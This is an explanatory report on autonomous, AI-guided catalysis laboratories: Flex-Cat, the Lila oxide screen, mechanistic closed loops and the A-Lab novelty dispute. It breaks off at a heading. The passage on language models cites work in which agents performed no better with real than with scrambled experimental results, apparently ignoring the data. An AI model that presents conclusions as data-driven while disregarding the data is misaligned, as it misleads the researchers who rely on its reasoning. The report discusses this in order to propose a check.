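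Flex-Cat found flexible ligands, which gave mostly one aldehyde under some conditions and mostly the other under different ones. The evidence for this doesn't depend on comparison with a baseline. Milad Abolhasani, who leads the NC State group, compares these ligands to dimmer switches. A plant using such a catalyst could respond to changes in demand by adjusting its operating conditions instead of replacing the catalyst, provided the reaction is fast enough at both ends of the range.

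The team also used the data to look for links between a ligand's structure and its selectivity and flexibility. These trends are the closest Flex-Cat comes to the rules that SLAC wants, but 16 ligands are a small sample for finding such rules. A loop can also distort the trends because it tests promising ligands often and poor ones rarely, and the range of results widens with more tests. If settings were random and results followed a bell curve, 100 tests would show a range about 60% wider than 10 tests would. A ligand could therefore look more flexible just because the software tested it more often. Testing every ligand under the same set of conditions would remove this bias.

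Alexander Miller, the University of North Carolina chemist who led the work with Abolhasani, says the platform helped the team understand how ligands and conditions together control selectivity. Competition from carbon monoxide may be why some ligands switch products. To check this, chemists would have to identify the rhodium compounds in the liquid under each set of conditions.

The 20-millilitre check matters because carbon monoxide and hydrogen have to dissolve before they can react, and they dissolve more easily in a small, well-stirred vessel. But a 20-cubic-metre production reactor would be a million times larger than the 20-millilitre vessel.

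### The cost of adding stability

None of Flex-Cat's three campaigns targeted stability. Adding it as a third goal would enlarge the front, because a recipe that is worse than another on the first two goals can still be more stable. For example, R would belong on the front if it lasted three times as long as Q.

Time is the larger problem. With 16 reactors, 680 one-hour tests take less than two days, not counting preparation. If each test lasted 100 hours, the same programme would take almost six months. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) reports that two of the institute's researchers, Scheurer and Reuter, think testing is usually already the slowest step in catalysis research. They expect new kinds of test to help more than robots that carry out the old ones.

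Lila Sciences, an American start-up, has built a loop that does include stability. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for solid catalysts that make oxygen from acidic water, the harder half of splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. Robots did more than 90% of the laboratory work, and people carried samples between machines. The loop screened 2,942 metal oxides at about 240 a week.

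The team ran each oxide at a fixed current for ten minutes and then put it through a short stress test. They measured the overpotential, which is the voltage the reaction needs beyond the theoretical minimum, and used X-rays to see how much metal the sample had lost. They then tested selected catalysts for up to 4 hours and the best for up to 1,000 hours. Testing all 2,942 oxides for 1,000 hours each would have taken 336 reactor-years.

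The short tests were good at weeding out failures but much worse at ranking the survivors. Cobalt-rich oxides with a little zirconium looked attractive because they contain no precious metals, but they lost a lot of metal in the screen and failed within 4 hours. Among the survivors, plain palladium oxide behaved much like two versions with small additions after ten minutes, one with nickel and tantalum and the other with indium and manganese. The stress test then improved all three. In the long test, the overpotential of the plain oxide passed 0.5 volts after about 200 hours and that of the nickel-tantalum version after about 470, while the indium-manganese version was still below that level after 1,000 hours.

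Metal loss was also a poor predictor of lifetime. The best palladium compositions lost roughly 25 to 40% of their metal in the screen, and at that rate they would have lost all of it long before 1,000 hours. A SLAC team that relies on short tests will need to run at least a few long ones to check whether the short tests predict lifetime.

Other groups have also found better catalysts for this reaction. Edward Sargent of Northwestern University and colleagues ran 379 experiments and found seven ruthenium oxides with better trade-offs between activity and stability than the previous best, according to *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026), published by the Trienens Institute, which Sargent directs.

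### Dissolved molecules and solid surfaces

Flex-Cat's catalysts are homogeneous, meaning that they are in the same phase as the reacting molecules, here a liquid. In heterogeneous catalysis, an interface separates the catalyst from the reacting molecules, and performance depends on surface area and active sites (Advincula and Chen, 2026, *Chemical Reaction Engineering and Catalysis*). SLAC hasn't named its catalysts, but the team's background in X-ray studies of working surfaces suggests that they are solids.

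Bayesian optimization works for both solid and dissolved catalysts, and the Lila project shows that an autonomous loop can handle solids. But dissolved catalysts are easier to model. Each Flex-Cat experiment can start with fresh liquid and a ligand of known structure, so one test needn't affect the next. Dissolved catalysts can also decay, but the next vessel gets a new dose.

Earlier tests can change how a solid catalyst performs in later ones. For example, a catalyst might give a result of 60 at 200 °C, then only 45 at the same temperature after an hour at 300 °C. A model given only the temperature would predict about 52 and treat the difference as random error, missing the damage that a stability study should find. The team could use a fresh sample for every test, which requires more preparation, or return to a standard condition at intervals to check whether the catalyst has changed.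 It could also include the sample's history in the model, but this would enormously increase the number of possible experiments.

Such changes aren't always harmful. Jenewein and colleagues found that their indium-manganese catalyst grew a needle-like structure during operation, which they link to its long life. Most electrocatalysts change in use, as copper does, and the Lila team notes that simulations of the original material therefore predict performance poorly. The composition in an autonomous loop's database may describe the starting ingredients rather than the working catalyst. X-ray measurements during operation could characterize the working catalyst, but neither Flex-Cat nor the Lila screen has them.

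### Where people and language models fit in

Some of Flex-Cat's developers have also written about the obstacles to autonomous laboratories. In *Autonomous catalysis research with human–AI–robot collaboration*, Orouji, Bennett and colleagues (2025) list the supply of data, the link between computation and experiment, and the difficulty of building platforms that scale up. They argue that people must keep checking the data, testing machine-generated hypotheses and setting benchmarks to catch AI errors. *Roadmap for transforming heterogeneous catalysis with artificial intelligence* adds that models often don't generalize well and that their decisions can be hard to interpret.

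Some evidence suggests that people can speed up a loop as well as check it. In another project from Sargent's group, a robotic platform tested 300 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into propylene, and after each round researchers adjusted how the model weighted different chemical properties. The Trienens Institute credits automation with a 33-fold speedup over conventional screening and human guidance with another fivefold, for a combined 165-fold. The fivefold figure is more interesting for SLAC because it compares one automated search with another.

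Scheurer and Reuter argued in January 2025 that AI could choose good experiments within a framework but couldn't yet question the framework itself. AI models have improved a great deal since then. ISAAC's agents, for example, are supposed to propose rival explanations themselves.

In the Lila loop, a statistical model ranks the candidates, and a language model only picks from the top of the list and explains its choice. Jenewein and colleagues cite work on genetics and molecules in which language-model agents did no worse when researchers scrambled the experimental results, which suggests that the agents had relied on prior knowledge and ignored the data. When the Lila team replayed its own search, a program that switched between scoring rules improved the front faster than any fixed rule, and reached the palladium family in fewer experiments than a leading language model did. The replay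 may favour the Lila program, because its own earlier choices helped determine which oxides were in the data. SLAC could run the scrambling test with little effort to check whether its "reasoning" responds to experiments at all.

### A different target and a smaller budget

SLAC describes its goal as scientific understanding, whereas Chemical Online's *Caltech Joins The Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Caltech's July project aims to create a new kind of chemical refinery. SLAC's goal calls for a different rule for scoring possible experiments. Yu and colleagues distinguish Bayesian optimization from Bayesian experimental design, which selects the experiments likely to provide the most information. Both methods can use much the same surrogate model and update it in much the same way.

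SLAC will probably also be able to run far fewer experiments. An X-ray beam usually examines one sample at a time, so parallel reactors can age many catalysts at once but can't speed up the X-ray measurements. If each measurement took an hour, 680 would take 28 days of uninterrupted beam time. In a few days, the team could make perhaps a tenth as many.

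## Three experiments that looked for mechanisms and rules

Flex-Cat and the Lila loop searched mainly for good catalysts, and learning how those catalysts work was secondary. In a few other automated experiments, explanation was part of the task. Three of these come close to what SLAC plans, though people still did much of the reasoning in each.

### An electron transfer followed by a reaction

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous closed-loop mechanistic investigation of molecular electrochemistry via automation*, built a platform that checks whether a reaction follows a particular mechanism and, if so, measures its speed. In this mechanism, called EC, a molecule gains or loses an electron at an electrode (E) and then reacts with something in the solution (C). They studied cobalt tetraphenylporphyrin, a cobalt atom held in a flat organic ring. With an extra electron, the cobalt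 can attack an organohalide, a carbon compound that contains chlorine, bromine or iodine, and bond to its carbon. Many metal-catalysed reactions include such a step.

The platform looks for this mechanism with cyclic voltammetry, which sweeps an electrode's voltage down and back up while recording the current. The current peaks as the cobalt takes up electrons on the way down, then peaks in the other direction as the cobalt returns them on the way up. Cobalt that has bonded to carbon can't return its electron, so the return peak shrinks. The ratio of the return peak to the forward peak is close to 1 if the cobalt doesn't react and falls as the reaction speeds up.

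A higher concentration of organohalide speeds up the chemical step, and a slower sweep gives it more time. The rate constant that the experimenter observes is

k(observed) = k₀ × [RX]ⁿ

where [RX] is the organohalide's concentration, n says how steeply the rate depends on it, and k₀ is the constant the team wanted. For 1-bromobutane, k₀ is about 31 litres per mole per second and n is close to 1. At 10 millimoles per litre, the observed constant is therefore 0.31 per second. The voltage went up to about 0.3 volts past the point where cobalt takes up its electron and then came back, which takes 6 seconds at 0.1 volts per second and 0.6 seconds at 1 volt per second. Ignoring diffusion, about 16% of the cobalt would still have its electron after the slow sweep and 83% after the fast one. If no reaction followed the electron transfer, the ratio would hardly change with sweep rate, so several sweeps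 at different rates reveal far more than one.

The calculation of k₀ is valid only when the peak ratio lies between 0.65 and 0.75. To find out how rare such conditions are, the team first ran the platform without a closed loop. The platform recorded 2,520 voltammograms in about 50 hours, and only 4.2% of the range it covered gave a usable ratio.

The closed loop has two stages. In the first, a neural network examines six voltammograms at a time and assigns a probability to each of five textbook mechanisms, while Bayesian optimization searches for the conditions that give EC the highest probability. If that probability never exceeds 50%, the software stops. Otherwise, in the second stage, it fits a surface that predicts the peak ratio under all conditions, picks conditions where the ratio should fall in the usable range, and refits the surface after each measurement. For 1-bromobutane, this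 took 204 voltammograms and 12 hours, over a concentration range 50 times wider than before. Three runs gave a k₀ of 31 ± 1, close to the published value of 30. In a simulation without the refitting, the software found usable conditions only about half as often.

The platform's time saving is smaller when the comparison is with a human chemist. Sheng and colleagues assume that a chemist needs an hour for each set of six voltammograms, so the 33 sets for a typical organohalide would take 33 hours. The platform took 14 hours, nearly 60% less, but an experienced chemist might need fewer sets.

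The team measured rate constants spanning seven orders of magnitude for up to 30 organohalides. As a check, they also tried acetonitrile, which doesn't react with the cobalt, and the software correctly stopped after the first stage. It also stopped for 4-chlorobutyronitrile, which does react. This was surprising because otherwise identical molecules with one more or one fewer carbon atom follow the EC mechanism. Researchers repeated the measurements by hand, ruled out impurities and a fouled electrode, and confirmed that the compound behaves differently. They suspect that it takes the cobalt's electron without bonding to the cobalt.

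People also drew the main chemical conclusion, using rate constants from the platform that were consistent enough to compare. They found that, among benzyl bromides that differ only in a side group, the reaction is generally faster when that group pulls electrons more strongly. Together with other evidence, this suggests that the cobalt attacks the carbon directly and pushes the halogen out in the same step.

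The neural network was trained on simulated voltammograms of five mechanisms, so it couldn't have identified any others. A successor, EchemNet, covers nine. Sheng and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce similar or even identical voltammograms, so more training won't remove every ambiguity. The search rule also selects conditions where EC seems most likely, which aren't necessarily those where EC is easiest to distinguish from other mechanisms.

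### From a stalled search to a tested hypothesis

Sheng's software started with a list of mechanisms, whereas Angello, Friday and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop transfer enables artificial intelligence to yield chemical knowledge*, tried to derive an explanation from the data. They studied why some light-absorbing molecules, which have uses such as organic solar cells, survive sunlight much longer than others. These molecules aren't catalysts, but the study concerns stability, the hardest of SLAC's three properties.

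The team could build 2,200 molecules from a set of building blocks. They scored a molecule by multiplying the time it took to lose 20% of its light absorption by how well its absorption matched sunlight. The robot that assembled the molecules succeeded about 60% of the time, so the software kept a list of similar molecules as substitutes. Over five rounds the team made 30 molecules. The average score of the best five rose by more than 500% and then levelled off.

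After each round, the team also fitted models that predict a molecule's lifetime from 114 calculated properties. Earlier research had focused on the lowest triplet state, a relatively long-lived excited state in which a molecule can hold absorbed energy. But the best models relied on triplet states at much higher energies, around 4 electronvolts. Molecules with many such states tended to break down sooner.

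With 114 properties and only 30 molecules, a match like this could easily be a coincidence, since there are 6,441 ways to pick just two of the properties. The team therefore tested the idea on 14 new molecules from the full set of 2,200, seven that the model rated highly and seven that it rated poorly. Both groups had the same average match to sunlight. The highly rated molecules scored 165 on average, and the poorly rated ones scored 97. If the groups didn't differ, a gap like this would turn up about once in 40 tries. One of the poorly rated molecules did very well, and it combined features that none of the original 30 had.

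This result supports the model's predictions, but another property that tends to accompany the high-energy states could also have produced it. The team's solvent, chlorobenzene, has a triplet state at 4.1 electronvolts, so they proposed that it passes energy to the dissolved molecules, which then break down. If so, the molecules should last longer in a solvent that can't do this. Three molecules became 90 to 150% more stable in toluene and a further 10 to 100% more stable in decane. The gains were larger for molecules with more high-energy states.

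The step from toluene to decane is better evidence for energy transfer than the step from chlorobenzene to toluene. Toluene's triplet state has about the same energy as chlorobenzene's, so energy transfer doesn't explain why toluene helped so much. Toluene's greater chemical stability may be the reason. Decane's triplet state lies above 7 electronvolts, too high to be reached, so energy transfer can account for the further 10 to 100% improvement, though this is based on only three molecules. The team also tested a compound that drains energy from triplet states. Adding it to the chlorobenzene improved stability by 20%, but attaching it to the best molecule reduced stability by 75%. The team suggests that the energy reached the molecule in two hops, which may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

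The optimizer could choose only the molecule, and every test used chlorobenzene, so it could not have found the better solvents. People noticed that the solvent's energy matched the energy in the models, and they thought of changing the solvent. Angello and colleagues therefore call their approach human-in-the-loop. A SLAC loop that varies only a catalyst's composition could stall in the same way if the problem lay in the electrolyte.

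### Chemists who edit the model

Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) made people part of their search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene or propane, which both have three carbon atoms. Their paper, *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, comes from the propylene project in Edward Sargent's group, for which the Trienens Institute reports a 165-fold speedup.

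The researchers chose 15 metallic elements and began with 120 catalysts, made from each element alone and every pair in equal parts. Five main rounds of 30 catalysts each followed, and the final data set covers 300 compositions. Robots made the powders, and ten small electrolysers tested them in parallel.

Between rounds, chemists edited the model that chose the next samples. It is a generalized additive model, which in simplified form calculates

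score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each x is one property of the catalyst, such as whether it contains silver or how strongly it is expected to bind a certain molecule. Each f is a curve that gives that property's contribution to the score. Because the contributions are added together, a chemist can look at one curve and redraw it if it makes no chemical sense, which a typical neural network doesn't allow.

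The first batch suggested that catalysts with and without copper work differently, so the chemists raised the scores of elements that had produced three-carbon molecules. They also redrew curves for two calculated energies related to how carbon atoms join. In the early rounds, the edited models sorted good catalysts from bad ones better than the unedited models did. In the fourth round, the edited model identified all ten of the best catalysts but wrongly flagged two others. By the fifth round the advantage had disappeared, presumably because the data by then contained the knowledge the chemists had added. The chemists' knowledge was most useful when data were scarce, as they will be in a nine-month project.

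The best catalyst was 98% copper and 2% indium. Its Faradaic efficiency for propylene was 2.0%, meaning that only 2.0% of the electrons went into making propylene, but the team reports that this is better than earlier catalysts achieved under practical conditions. The catalyst ran for 30 hours, and the team considers more than 500 necessary for practical use.

The 165-fold speedup is a composite score that combines speed and labour, and it comes from simulated searches of a virtual landscape that the team built from its own data. Kim and colleagues estimate that a conventional search would have taken about 34 weeks. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comment that Sargent co-wrote, gives 60 weeks, compared with five for the actual search. By these estimates, the search was 7 to 12 times faster. The fivefold gain from human guidance is also a simulated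 result, and the landscape may favour human guidance because people helped choose the data used to build it.

The team then used the 300 compositions to look for mechanisms. On copper-containing catalysts, propylene output rose and fell with ethylene output, which suggests that both begin when two bound carbon monoxide molecules join. Without copper, the outputs of all hydrocarbons with one to three carbon atoms tended to rise and fall together. On these catalysts, bound carbon monoxide probably picks up hydrogen first, and the resulting fragments then link into chains.

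A separate statistical model supported the same conclusion. Its most important quantity was the energy needed to add hydrogen to bound carbon monoxide, which tended to be low for catalysts that made propane and high for those that made propylene. The chemists' first edit had favoured low values in a search for propylene, so on this point it steered the search the wrong way. Because the result contradicted that edit, it wasn't simply something the chemists had put in themselves.

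Correlations like these can't establish a mechanism, so the team also ran direct tests on the copper-indium catalyst and on plain copper. They used molecular vibrations to identify what was bound to the catalysts as they worked, and varied what they fed in. Propylene formed faster from carbon dioxide than from carbon monoxide, which suggests that an intermediate formed before carbon monoxide also takes part. Adding formate made little difference, which helped narrow down which intermediate it was. The team didn't run such tests on the catalysts without copper, so the evidence for the propane route is still only correlational. Huerta and colleagues describe both routes as testable hypotheses, which seems right.

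### The many-to-one problem

All three teams faced the many-to-one problem that Medford and colleagues describe. One reacting substance and two simple rate laws are enough to show how different mechanisms can produce the same data:

r = kc

r = kc/(1 + Kc)

Here r is the reaction rate, c the concentration, and k and K are constants. In the simpler law, the surface always has room, so doubling the concentration doubles the rate. The other law allows for sites that fill up. If molecules bind and leave quickly, the share of sites that remain free is 1/(1 + Kc), where K measures how tightly the molecules bind. The rate is then proportional to the concentration times the share of free sites. With k = 1 and K = 0.1 in made-up units, the laws predict:

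| Concentration | r = kc | r = kc/(1 + Kc) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.1 |

Suppose the sites do fill up, and a laboratory measures rates to within 5% at concentrations from 0.1 to 1. A straight line with k = 0.95 stays within 5% of the true curve over that range, so the laboratory would probably report the simpler law.

Chemists often summarize such data by a reaction order, which is the exponent n when the rate is proportional to cⁿ, where c is the concentration. For the rate law in which sites fill up, the order is 1/(1 + Kc), so it falls from 1 towards 0 as the concentration rises. Two laboratories working at opposite ends of the concentration range could therefore correctly report different orders.

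Zeng, Padia and colleagues (2024), in *Nonidealities in CO2 Electroreduction Mechanisms Revealed by Automation-Assisted Kinetic Analysis*, found a real case of this. Their robot tested up to ten electrochemical cells in sequence to see how three catalysts, two cobalt and one iron, turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. One of the cobalt catalysts was the compound that Sheng's platform studied. The effect of bicarbonate from the electrolyte changed with voltage, which a study at a single voltage would have missed. On both cobalt catalysts, bicarbonate slowed the reaction at mild voltages and sped it up at stronger ones. On the iron catalyst, it slowed the reaction more as the voltage became stronger.

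For the cobalt catalysts, the team proposes that bicarbonate blocks the active sites at mild voltages, while at strong voltages the electrode repels it and it serves mainly as a source of hydrogen ions. This explains the trends but doesn't fit all the numbers. Another weakness is that the measured products account for only about 60% of the current. The team thinks oxygen from the other electrode used up the rest. Rates for one of the cobalt catalysts were up to ten times lower than in earlier manual experiments, although the trends agreed.

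### Measuring where explanations disagree

A single measurement at high concentration isn't enough to show which law is right, even though the two laws' predictions are far apart there. If the rate at a concentration of 10 is 5, the law in which sites fill up fits, but so does the simpler law with k = 0.5. A measurement at low concentration has to determine k before the one at high concentration can test the laws.

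Software can make this choice with a score such as

D = (r₁ − r₂)² / (σ² + s₁² + s₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rival predictions, s₁ and s₂ their uncertainties and σ the measurement error. Suppose that, after some measurements at low concentration, the laws predict 0.95 and 0.91 at a concentration of 1, and all three errors are 0.05. D is then about 0.2. At a concentration of 10, suppose they predict 9.5 and 5, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 1.5 and a measurement error of 0.5. D is about 7, so the software should measure there. The uncertainties are in the formula because a large gap between two wild guesses means little.

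The same approach works for more than two explanations. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for designing such experiments, includes a test problem with four rival rate laws for two reactants. The laws differ in which reactant appears in the denominator and whether the denominator is squared. The software starts with five random experiments and may add as many as 40 more. An experiment that separates the two leading laws may not separate the other two, so one that separates all four moderately well can be better.

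Sometimes an experiment can't reach the concentrations at which the two laws clearly differ. At 25 °C and normal pressure, only about 33 millimoles of carbon dioxide dissolve in a litre of water. If K is 1 litre per mole, the two laws differ by just 3% at that limit. Higher pressure would dissolve more gas, but it might also change the catalyst. Other effects can also look like filled sites. For example, the rate also levels off if molecules reach the surface too slowly, so the experimenter has to check that faster stirring doesn't change the rate.

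A straight line doesn't show which law is right either, because the law with filling sites becomes the simpler one when K is zero. If the rate stays within 5% of a straight line up to a concentration of 100, and k is known from other measurements, then K is below about 0.0005. The measurement can't show that K is exactly zero, though this may not matter in practice.

### When no concentration can separate them

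Some rival mechanisms predict the same rate under all conditions. In the law with filling sites, the molecules that react may come straight from the liquid and hit a free site, while bound molecules only block sites. Alternatively, the bound molecules may be the ones that react. The share of occupied sites is Kc/(1 + Kc), so if bound molecules react with a constant q, the rate is qKc/(1 + Kc), which is the same law with k = qK. No steady rate measurement at any concentration can therefore show which mechanism is right. The difference matters because a chemist would want weaker binding in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

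Measurements that disturb a reaction and follow its response might show whether the molecules that react are bound to the catalyst or come straight from the gas or liquid. Medford and colleagues list several, including one that switches the incoming gas to a version with a different isotope. If bound molecules react, the product should contain the old isotope for a short time after the switch, whereas if molecules react straight from the gas or liquid, the new isotope should appear in the product at once. This works only if the bound molecules don't swap places with new ones faster than the instrument can follow.

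The problem isn't limited to surfaces. In *Algebraic Methods for Inferring Biochemical Networks*, Craciun, Pantea and Rempala (2008) give an example of two networks in which a molecule splits into two pieces of type A, B or C, but the possible pairs differ. Suppose that in the first network, out of every seven molecules, one becomes two As, two become an A and a B each, and four become two Cs each. In the second, one becomes two Bs, four become an A and a C each, and two become two Cs each. Both networks yield four As, two Bs and eight Cs from seven molecules. The concentrations follow the same equations, so even perfect concentration data couldn't reveal which network is real.

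Craciun and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement under many conditions that change the rate constants. Each network can produce only certain combinations of products, so the results may eventually spread over a region that fits one network better than the other. Observing single reaction events would also help, because each B forms with an A in the first network and with another B in the second. *Identifiability of Stochastically Modelled Reaction Networks* (2020) explores how random fluctuations can reveal such differences. This approach is more promising for the small numbers of molecules in a living cell than for a reactor, where the fluctuations mostly average out.

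X-ray spectra would give SLAC another kind of evidence, because two mechanisms with the same rate law may leave the metal in different states. But spectra can be ambiguous too, as they were for copper hydroxide and copper oxide. The best hope is that spectra and rate data will each rule out explanations that the other leaves open.

### AI agents that propose and separate mechanisms

More recently, AI agents have taken on some of the work that people did in these experiments. ARCHE, the system in *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026), proposes competing mechanisms and tests them with quantum-chemical calculations. Given only the ingredients and conditions of a known reaction, it found all nine published transition states (the arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier) and three more in less than 24 hours,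 with no human help.

Li and colleagues also gave ARCHE an unpublished reaction that runs under blue light. ARCHE evaluated six ways the reaction might start. One type of pathway had an energy barrier of 46 kilocalories per mole, so at room temperature it would take longer than the age of the universe. Another required the starting molecule to absorb the light directly, which takes at least 102.8 kilocalories per mole, or 75.8 with a phosphorus compound attached, but the blue light supplies only 63.6. ARCHE ruled these out and chose a plausible pathway through radicals (molecules with an unpaired electron). It didn't run any new laboratory experiments, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of the calculations.

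In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested whether agents can choose experiments that distinguish between mechanisms. They simulated 200 catalytic reactions, each with one of 20 known mechanisms. An agent could run five experiments per reaction and choose the starting concentrations. After each experiment, it learned how well every mechanism fitted the data so far.

The best of the ten agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the mechanism more often than two simpler methods did. One method spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other used Bayesian optimization to reduce uncertainty about the mechanism. Spacing experiments evenly worked better than Bayesian optimization, and as well as or better than several of the agents. Newer models have come out since, so agents can probably do better now.

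Weaker agents usually recognized which mechanisms were still possible but had more trouble finding an experiment to distinguish them. In one case, the catalyst either activated by itself or needed an extra molecule of the starting material to activate. A strong agent proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which should stall only the second mechanism. A weaker one added some of the product, which had little to do with how the two mechanisms differed. Telling the agents to reason step by step made their predictions more specific but didn't clearly improve their accuracy.

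The most accurate method fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data, simulated many possible experiments under each one, and picked the experiment that should reduce the uncertainty most. This method wasn't a language model. A language model agent that could call on such a simulator might do better than the agent or the simulator alone, though Kuroki and colleagues didn't test this combination. The correct mechanism was always among the 20 candidates, which SLAC can't count on with a real catalyst.

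## Where automated research has gone wrong

Software that chooses from a list of possible explanations can match the data well and still give the wrong answer if the right explanation isn't on the list. Critics say this happened at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab that makes inorganic powders. Its developers announced 41 new materials in November 2023. In March 2024 a group of chemists argued that none of them was new, and in 2026 the developers corrected their paper.

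### What A-Lab did

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes a full closed loop. The team picked targets that calculations predicted to be stable and that were missing from the main database of known crystal structures. An AI model trained on published recipes generated up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product for an eight-minute X-ray measurement. If no recipe gave a product that was more than half target compound, the software planned new ones.

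Most of A-Lab's successes came from published recipes. By the corrected count, it made 36 materials, and only six of them needed recipes generated by the loop.

The loop improved the synthesis of a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. One route passed through two intermediate compounds that release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom when they react to form the target. The software found a route through a different intermediate, which releases 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

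### Why a known material can look new

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays reflecting off successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between matching layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A scan across the angles gives a series of peaks that depends on the structure. Diffraction shows how the atoms repeat over long distances, unlike X-ray absorption, which the copper experiment used to find an element's chemical state.

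One of A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. In the predicted structure, the nickel atoms have fixed places, so layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium. Layers of the same kind are 4.20 ångströms apart, which produces a peak at a diffraction angle (2θ) of 21.1° with ordinary laboratory X-rays (wavelength 1.54 ångströms). But if the two metals share the same places at random, a quarter of the metal atoms in every layer are nickel on average. The layers in between then reflect just as strongly but exactly out of step, which cancels the peak. Every peak of this disordered version also appears in the pattern of the ordered one.

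Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that A-Lab's sample had no peak at 21.1°. They conclude that it was a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a family of materials that chemists have long studied as catalysts. The sample's structure repeats every 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from the distance in pure magnesium oxide (4.214) to that in nickel oxide (4.172), which supports their conclusion. So the product had the intended composition, but it was a known material.

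Other cases are harder to settle. X-rays scatter off electrons, so metals with similar numbers of electrons are difficult to tell apart. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the ordered and disordered forms of an oxide of lead, tin and antimony that A-Lab reported have almost identical X-ray patterns. Chemists had already described the disordered form in the 1980s. For an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak that would have settled the question lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

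### How the software read the patterns

For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known structures containing the same elements, plus the computed structure of the target. The software ran 100 variants of the network and used the share that gave the same answer as its confidence. All the variants were trained on the same list of structures, so if the correct structure was missing from that list, they could all give the same wrong answer.

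The target's computed structure was always ordered because the standard calculations require a whole atom at every site and can't handle fractions such as a quarter of a nickel atom. This limitation is common in computational searches for materials.

A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which calculates a pattern from a proposed structure and adjusts quantities such as layer spacing and particle size to minimize the overall mismatch with the measured pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that no such mismatch score is enough to identify a material.

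An invented example illustrates their point. Fit scores typically add up the squared mismatch at each point of the scan, in units of the random error. With 4,500 points, random error alone contributes about 4,500. Suppose the model predicts a small peak that isn't there, putting 30 points off by three units each. That adds 270. Slightly wrong peak shapes that put every point off by a quarter of a unit would add about 280. The missing peak can disprove the proposed structure, while the wrong shapes hardly matter, but both raise the score by about the same amount.

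In a closed loop, such a mistake also affects later experiments. A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software identified more than half of the product as the target, so a false success ended the search. The software also kept a database of observed reactions and used it to skip recipes, so a misidentified compound could have ruled out untested recipes.

### What the critics accepted

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 materials, the original 41 and two that A-Lab's developers had made by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand. The developers classed seven of the 43 as partial successes because the target made up less than half of the product. The critics found at least one serious problem in 35 of the other 36. In 24 cases, the data did not show that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. In 18, the fit was too poor to support a conclusion.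 In eight, the developers had fitted a different structure from the one they had predicted. Three materials were already in the database of known structures.

The critics accept that the team probably identified three of the materials correctly, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. One of the three needed the regrinding by hand. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, which also best demonstrates the loop, had convincing X-ray data.

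The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, which weakens their own fits, and they don't present those fits as definitive. But they can dispute the claim of novelty without proving what each sample was. Anyone who announces a new material has to show that known ones can't explain the data, and for most of the 43 the original paper didn't do this.

### What the developers conceded and defended

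Chemistry World (2024) reported that Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better than A-Lab had, but said the aim was to see what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not support the claim that A-Lab had discovered 41 materials.

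The developers gave up that claim in a 2026 *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand and reclassified four compounds as inconclusive, because known materials could explain the same peaks. The paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

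| | Compounds attempted | Compounds made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 | 41 |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrected paper, 2026 | 57 | 36 | No longer claimed |

A-Lab's developers still maintain that it identified 36 of 40 products correctly. They say their reanalysis shows that, for each of the 36, only a fit that includes the target matches the data satisfactorily. Independent reviewers assessed the reanalysis, so it is stronger evidence than the original fits.

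Much of the remaining gap between 3 and 36 comes from how success is defined. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, provided the composition and basic crystal structure are right. By that standard, the mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides is a success, and A-Lab is a useful machine for making powders to order. Leeman and colleagues reject the standard because atomic order affects a material's properties. In perovskites, a large family of oxides, atomic order influences how well they work as catalysts. A catalysis project should side with the critics here, because a rule that relates activity to the arrangement of atoms would be wrong if the arrangement in the database existed only in a calculation.

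The same confusion occurred with MatterGen, an AI model that designs crystals. The model proposed an oxide of tantalum and chromium as a new compound, and chemists made it in a disordered form. A later crystallographic analysis found that the material they made was identical to one first described in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data.

### Checks against false discoveries

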